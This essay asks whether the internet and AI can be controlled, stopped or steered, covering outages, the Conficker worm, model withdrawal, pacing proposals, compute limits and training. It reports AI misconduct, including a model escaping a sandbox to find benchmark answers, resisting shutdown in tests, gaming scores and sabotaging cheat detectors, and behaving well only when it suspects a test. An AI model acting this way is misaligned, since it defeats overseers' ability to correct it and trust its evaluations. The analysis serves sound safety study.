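On 20 October 2025 the messaging app Signal, the game Roblox, the British bank Lloyds and the website of Britain's tax office all had trouble at once because they depended on Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Thousands of companies rent computers there instead of running their own.

The outage began with a small fault in a program that Amazon used to keep the list of addresses for one of its databases up to date. Amazon ran several copies of the program in case one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced the current list with an old one, just as another copy was deleting outdated lists. The second copy deleted the list now in use, which left the database with no address, and the software could not repair this by itself. Engineers restored the list by hand in under three hours, but other services in Virginia that relied on the database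 had failed as a result, so the full recovery took about 15 hours.

Four weeks later, a change to one of Cloudflare's databases doubled the size of a file that helps detect bots, and the software that read the file crashed on machines around the world. Roughly a fifth of websites use Cloudflare, and many of them, including X and ChatGPT, were unavailable for several hours.

The routing system worked properly on both days. Packets could reach Virginia by many paths, but the computers there couldn't find their own database. The internet's design protects it against broken links between networks, but it can't protect customers who all depend on the same supplier when that supplier fails. Each customer chose sensibly, since Amazon is cheap and seldom fails, and no one decided that a bank and a children's game should go down at the same time.

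Firms can also use this position deliberately. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. Amazon could have kept it offline permanently if there had been no other hosting companies.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, many people control parts of the internet. Iran's government decides who can connect, China's decides what most of its citizens read, and Amazon's engineers keep its data centres running nearly every day. The claim that nobody is in control is much closer to the truth for a shopkeeper in Isfahan, whose options were a VPN she couldn't afford and a terminal that might put her in prison. It is also true of humanity as a whole, which has no way to decide what the internet should be for, let alone enforce the decision.

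### The worm that outlived its owners

Software can spread across all of these networks without any owner's consent. The Conficker worm, a self-copying program, appeared in November 2008 and got into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had just released a fix, but by January 2009 about a third of machines still didn't have it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the attempt to get rid of the worm.

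Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one address to give the machines orders, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day. Microsoft, ICANN, researchers and the companies that register web addresses formed a working group, which worked out how the machines generated the lists and took over the addresses in advance. The group made small mistakes twice in March 2009, and the worm's creators used these gaps to install a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. They then used the worm to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people.

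The working group still partly succeeded. It cut most of the infected machines off from the people controlling them, who gave up, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind the fake software. But nobody could remove the worm from all the computers it had already infected. Six years after it appeared, nearly a million machines still had it. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had made no visible difference. The number of infected machines was falling even more slowly than the use of the old version of Windows that many of them ran.

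The failure is less alarming than it sounds, because a worm that can no longer receive commands does little damage. Some internet providers may have decided that it wasn't worth phoning their customers. With more money and some compulsion, the defenders could probably have reached many more of the machines. Even so, the case shows that people can disable a program long before they can remove all its copies, and the same worry applies to published model weights.

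Conficker's authors programmed it in advance to switch off Windows updates, disable antivirus programs and block the websites of security companies. These defences could make the worm look as though it was fighting back. Its authors also devised the longer list of addresses after defenders blocked the shorter one. The worm and its authors together would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, as a thermostat and its designers do.

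The worm alone would fail because it cannot change its method. During Egypt's shutdown in 2011, some infected computers could still send packets abroad but could not receive replies, and Dainotti and colleagues saw them keep probing for new victims there as before. Conficker likewise kept contacting addresses that defenders owned after its authors left. The AI-driven virus that Clark described can already change its method without an author sending a new version.

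## Whether AI can be switched off or withdrawn

Whether people can withdraw an AI model depends largely on who holds the copies. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can stop it in minutes, unless someone has stolen the weights. But it can't withdraw weights it has published, just as nobody could recall the Conficker worm, because the copies are on other people's machines. Halting AI development is harder in another way, because rivals would have to stop at about the same time.

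### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that so many paying customers asked for it back that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. Only subscribers regained access. OpenAI (2026) said that some of them needed more time to move their creative work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

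OpenAI then gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models were. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates its popularity, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people.

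OpenAI had complete control over whether ChatGPT offered the model. Users had no copy, so they could only complain or cancel their subscriptions. Their attachment delayed the withdrawal by six months, mainly because some of them were paying, but OpenAI still withdrew the model once it had a replacement that satisfied most people.

If a model that hospitals and banks used every day turned out to be dangerous, withdrawing it at short notice with no replacement would be harder than withdrawing GPT-4o. The company would lose revenue, and some customers might be seriously harmed. GPT-4o's history doesn't show how quickly a company would act in that situation.

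When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept offering the model to developers through its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which fits the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. But a company can cut power to its own servers without the model's cooperation. Resistance matters more if the model can interfere with the shutdown or has already copied itself elsewhere.

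### Weights that anyone can copy

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes specialised servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but people can rent them by the hour. If Moonshot wanted to withdraw the model, it could delete its own copy and ask websites to stop offering the file, but this wouldn't affect anyone who had already downloaded it. Moonshot also couldn't make those people install a safer version or stop them from training the model to ignore its safeguards.

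Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take the model away from its users. This worries safety researchers, but it also protects users from a company's change of plan or a government's censorship. GPT-4o's admirers would have welcomed that protection if OpenAI had published the model's weights.

A developer therefore has to choose its precautions before it publishes a model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, which it announced in October 2026 with a promise to publish the full weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. K3 had attracted scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train its next model differently after that incident, but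 it couldn't recall K3.

Moonshot measured the effect with a test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material solved 90.5 per cent, and the version Moonshot released solved 81 per cent. The precaution therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the public still got a model far better than K3 at exploiting such flaws.

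Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid raising the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. By its own count it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent. But attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead, so the precaution did little to hold them back. They could also retrain K3.1 Pro on the missing material. Retraining it is probably harder than undoing a model's training to refuse requests, since a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, but Moonshot's scores don't show how much harder.

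The AI-driven virus that Clark described runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so no AI company can cut off its access. If it depended on a hosted model, the provider could close its account. In the researchers' tests, the virus found flaws about 80 per cent of the time, exploited about 53 per cent of those and then copied itself in about 88 per cent of cases. Clark puts its overall success rate at about 37 per cent (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88).

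### If a dangerous AI had already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered a much worse case, in which copies of an AI have spread around the world and threaten human life and the US government. Vermeer assessed three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

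Vermeer assesses three ways to respond to a rogue AI. The first is to damage electronics on the ground with nuclear explosions in space. The effect would be uncertain, and the explosions would wreck infrastructure people need and could start a nuclear war. The second is to shut down the global internet, which might slow the AI's spread but would be very hard to carry out, disrupt essential services and probably not be fully effective. The third is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

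He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

Vermeer presents the analysis as preliminary, and it doesn't show that an AI would be unstoppable once it had spread. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which might achieve a lot. An AI as large as Kimi K3 can't run on a laptop, so investigators could look for the relatively few places able to run it. The virus that Clark described would be harder to find because its model fits on a single chip. Vermeer also assumes that the AI can keep running without people to maintain its machines, which no present system could do for long.

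### Rivals who would have to stop together

Governments could halt work on new models more easily than they could remove existing ones. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and most of the advanced chips they use come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The companies also use huge data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, roughly a ninefold increase by June 2026. A government can find a site that size by its electricity use and cut off its power.

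Halting AI development would do less harm than a blackout, because people could keep using existing models. But investors who had paid for the next models would lose a great deal, and so would AI companies' employees.

Stopping the best-known companies would not be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other companies could use some of the rest to catch up.

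Many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It warns that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control its results. The signatories say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a common pace, in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials (Axios' *AI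 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

The statement is good evidence that nobody currently controls the pace of the whole industry, but weaker evidence that the companies are powerless, since any of them could stop its own work tomorrow and accept the loss. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, was more precise when he commented on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

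Amodei has since shown how much slowing his company will accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He stated that pacing does not mean halting. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, so he evidently thinks a single company can stop.

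For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei has offered to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could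 keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, in which companies would shift much of their computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

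Antitrust law may also prevent competitors from agreeing to develop a product more slowly, because it forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support. Even a lawful agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

### Counting chips

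Most plans for enforcing a slowdown rely on computing power, because governments can count chips more easily than they can inspect ideas. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this approach made sense when the European Union drafted its AI Act. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90 to 99 per cent of the total computing, and models trained with more computing were generally more capable. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from data that other models produce, and the rules often don't count the computing used for these.

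Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, which showed how weak the link between training compute and capability had become. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Anthropic had supported as a starting point.

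IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which it expects to affect it more than most of its competitors.

A rough calculation shows what the lower figure would mean for anyone enforcing a halt. Suppose a leading AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A company with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations:

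10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

About 3,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in the same 96 days. They would draw about 4 megawatts, which is far easier to hide than the hundreds of megawatts that the largest AI data centres use. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a fifth each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years.

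backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, therefore calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. That is right for agreements meant to last many years. But Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, and its most capable ones may have used more. McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation for AI research. Developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run, and they need it to run large teams of AI agents. Counting chips could still slow the leaders, even if it can't stop a smaller group from copying what they did a year or two earlier.

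Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using a model's loss as one basis for limits. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text during the first stage of training, so better models have lower losses. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, for example, has a loss of −ln(1/8), or about 2.08. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

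A limit on loss would apply even to a developer who found a way to train with a tenth of the chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at hacking. Outsiders can't measure loss from satellite photographs, so they would need access to the company's records.

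### Tests that people could run

AI companies could practise withdrawing a model to find out how quickly they can do it, as the panel on the Iberian blackout wants grid operators to practise black starts. A company could withdraw a widely used model for a day without warning to learn how long it takes to stop every copy, including those in customers' cloud accounts, and which customers can't cope without it.

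Researchers in a secure laboratory could retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on the material Moonshot removed and record the cost of raising its score from 81 to 90.5 per cent. If this cost a few thousand dollars, removing the material would have achieved very little. If it cost about as much as training a new model, developers would have a partial substitute for a recall.

The most important unknown about stopping AI as a whole is how capable a model a determined group can build with a few thousand chips and published methods. Audited figures from every leading company would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. If models kept improving just as fast under Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap, counting chips would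 be a poor way to enforce a halt. If progress slowed sharply and Chinese companies accepted the same audits, it would be much harder to argue that nobody can stop AI.

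## How far training and law can steer AI

An AI company can sometimes steer a model in an afternoon by editing the instructions the model receives before every conversation or by adjusting the filters around it. By contrast, Spain needed nearly five years to introduce new voltage rules for its grid.

Filters can make a large difference to who can use a model and what they can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so anyone can use it, while most organisations have to apply for Mythos. When someone asks Fable for code that exploits a security flaw, its filters block the request and an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In early testing,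 Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

Filters don't change the model's own tendencies, though, and they don't help if someone steals the weights and runs the model without them. To change those tendencies, developers have to train the model.

### Rewarding a score

Developers train a language model's behavior rather than programming it line by line. In the first stage, the training software hides the next word of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make the real word more probable. After trillions of words, the model can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a blackmail letter.

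Developers then train the model to behave in the ways they prefer. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For programming and other tasks with a checkable result, developers can use an automatic test to reward correct answers. Developers choose the training text, the examples and the rewards, but they can't dictate what the model learns from them. Dog breeders had a similar problem when they bred pugs for flat faces and the dogs also developed breathing trouble.

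Suppose a company rewards a model for writing programs that pass ten tests. An honest attempt passes all ten 60 per cent of the time. The model can also write a fake, a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns stored answers. A fake always passes and is useless for anything else. At first only 2 per cent of the model's programs are fakes. If each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to its average reward, then after n rounds the odds of a fake are:

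(0.02 / 0.98) × (1 / 0.6)ⁿ

After ten rounds, 77 per cent of the programs are fakes. The share of programs that pass has risen from 61 to 91 per cent, while the share that really work has fallen from 59 to 14 per cent. Someone watching only the pass rate would think the training was going well.

Real training is more complicated, and developers penalise the fakes they find. But a penalty only affects fakes that are detected, so it can also favour those that are harder to spot.

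### Repairing ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct failures in another model. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it by retraining a small open model. Each agent read the research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

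The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. If a model answered 40 per cent of questions honestly before training and 85 per cent afterwards, the method closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This made it hard to succeed by gaming a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

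According to Anthropic, where Kirchner works, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because they made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and kept the best, whereas the researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result is better evidence that agents can easily search through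 many methods than that they have better ideas.

Another experiment is more relevant to future systems because a weaker model steered a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the experiment covered only the same ten failures.

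The agents cheated in 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The cheating did not affect the main results, but it is a small real example of agents pursuing a score instead of what it was meant to measure, which is the behavior the study was looking for ways to stop.

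People can already measure the failures described so far. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) is about the rest of alignment research, where even experts struggle to judge whether an answer is right. It argues that automated research could produce a convincing case that a model is safe while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

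### Fewer ways out of the sandbox

Large commercial models have also improved on some measures. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent, as Pogorelec reports.

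The improvement did not require a weaker model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026).

A rate of 3.1 per cent is still high for an agent that works all day. If an agent had 100 such opportunities, each with the same independent risk, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰). Ordinary work probably presents far fewer opportunities than a test designed to tempt a model, but companies run very large numbers of agents.

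Not every measure improves with each version. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false.

### When a lesson spreads

Training can also change behavior that developers never meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for coding help with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. None of the examples discussed morality, politics or AI.

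The researchers then asked the model questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time. In some, it said that AI should enslave people, and in others it encouraged a bored user to take dangerous amounts of medicine. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

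Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, because an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave harmful answers to other questions when the phrase was present and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

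Later experiments produced the same result with other training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, and the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, gave such answers.

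Faulty rewards can also have this effect. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

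OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model that bad examples had spoiled, so further training can help. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the effects of training are hard to foresee. Before publishing, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible results, and the researchers found the real ones on it very surprising. Training that sometimes changes unrelated behavior is much harder to control than training that errs in a consistent way.

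### Good behaviour in a test

Developers learn how well they have steered a model mainly by testing it, but newer models more often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. A good result could therefore reflect better steering or just more suspicion of tests. Suppose a model misuses credentials 40 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2.5 per cent of scenarios, it will misuse credentials in 39 per cent overall. If the next version suspects a test in 92 per cent of scenarios, the rate will fall to about 3 per cent, although its conduct in real situations hasn't improved.

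That is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that it explains the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent, but it is hard to rule out. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. That doesn't mean it believed it was in one, and a model may behave well for other reasons.

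In an earlier test by the institute, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models did better when researchers repeated the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

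Researchers can try to find out how much of a model's good behaviour depends on its suspecting a test. One way is to examine only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, though it may suspect one without saying so. Another is to find the internal activity that accompanies such suspicion and suppress it. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that suspicion had accounted for part of its good behaviour.

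This problem affects any overall judgement of a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company's report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

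Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

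If METR is right, the low risk rating is weak evidence that anyone can steer these models, because it reflects their limited capabilities rather than control over them. The rating will become less reassuring as models become more capable, unless developers can show that training and safeguards would still work.

### Steering by law

Governments mostly steer AI indirectly, by changing what companies must do or may sell. The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it became law in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, include managing risks, keeping records and making sure people can oversee the system.

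Most of those duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Even so, the first high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the law was proposed.

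The same amendment contained a ban that took much less time. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, which caused an international outcry. European lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, to the amendment they were already negotiating. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the outcry. Like the ban on CFCs, it covers a narrow, recognisable product. Few businesses were willing to defend these apps, and hospitals and banks did not depend on them. The ban will be harder to enforce against someone who runs an open model at home.

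The United States has relied more on laws it already had. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't need Congress to pass an AI law first. If a company told customers that an agent would stay within limits and knew that it often didn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

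The inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law. Consumer protection works better for promises made to customers than for accidents during development, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face during an evaluation. But Anthropic has said that the inquiry might lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

AI companies also make rules for themselves, which they can write quickly but can also loosen. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy. The latest version dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may be useful, but a rule does little to restrain a company that can change it when following it becomes expensive.

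The models change every few months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, and the one for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Mythos 5.1 followed, and then Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, making three new versions in 216 days, or one every 72 days on average. Europe postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months, and at that rate Anthropic would release six or seven more versions in that time.

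The comparison makes the law look worse than it is, because some of these versions are modest updates and a good rule doesn't need rewriting for each one. A duty to let a person overrule an AI's decision about a loan would make sense whichever model made the decision. Rules with technical thresholds go out of date much faster, as regulators found with the stock market's 250-point circuit breaker. Slow rulemaking is also a bigger problem for AI than for the grid, which changes more slowly. Most of Spain's power stations were the same when the voltage rules arrived as when work on the rules began.

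### Keeping up with capability

Steering keeps up with capability if developers can correct each more capable model at least as well as the last one. The improvement in the sandbox test would be much stronger evidence of this if it also appeared in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. In one measurement of ordinary use, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. If outside evaluators counted such actions in the same way for every version and the rate kept falling as agents took on longer tasks, that would be strong evidence that behaviour was improving outside tests too.

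Evidence that corrections last would also be useful. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements last through long training on other tasks. Someone could train a model they had made more honest to write better code for several weeks, then measure its honesty again. If it had become as deceptive as it was before the correction, developers would have to repeat the work after every gain in ability.

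Experiments can also take too long. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take five agents 15 hours of training time. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days to train and test, the five agents would need 90 days, which is longer than the average gap between versions of Mythos. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can skip most of the slow experiments. That would help if the predictions were good.

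Before training a model, developers could also publish predictions of how its behavior will change, including on subjects the training doesn't mention. If those predictions were usually right, surprises like Betley's would be getting rarer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough for outsiders to check, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, similarly thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold.

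The most persuasive result would be for METR, or another outside evaluator with full access, to conclude instead that the risk would stay low even if the model were capable of causing a catastrophe. An early test of the law will come on 2 December 2027, when Europe's duties for high-risk AI will either take effect or be delayed again.

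## Whether corporations and AI systems pursue goals of their own

The electric grid has no aims, and the people who trade in a market have too many different aims to act together. Corporations are a closer parallel to AI. An oil company can make a plan, change it when a new law blocks it, and still be following it after everyone who wrote it has retired. If people have lived for centuries alongside powerful organisations with goals of their own, AI agents may be less new than Aguirre thinks.

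### How a council can overrule all its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations really are agents. They count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. One of their examples is a small robot that sets cylinders upright when they fall over. Under this definition, a robot, a company or a court can be an agent without having feelings.

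A company can easily have a goal that none of its members has. Everyone at a tobacco firm might work there only for the salary and prefer that people smoked less, but the firm would still try to sell more cigarettes. It is harder to see how an organisation could reach a judgement that its members reject, but List and Pettit use a voting problem to show how this can happen.

Suppose three councillors must decide what to do about the tannery on the town's river. They vote on whether its waste is poisoning the river, whether the council should close the tannery if so, and whether the council should close it.

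| | The waste is poisoning the river | If so, the council should close the tannery | The council should close the tannery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

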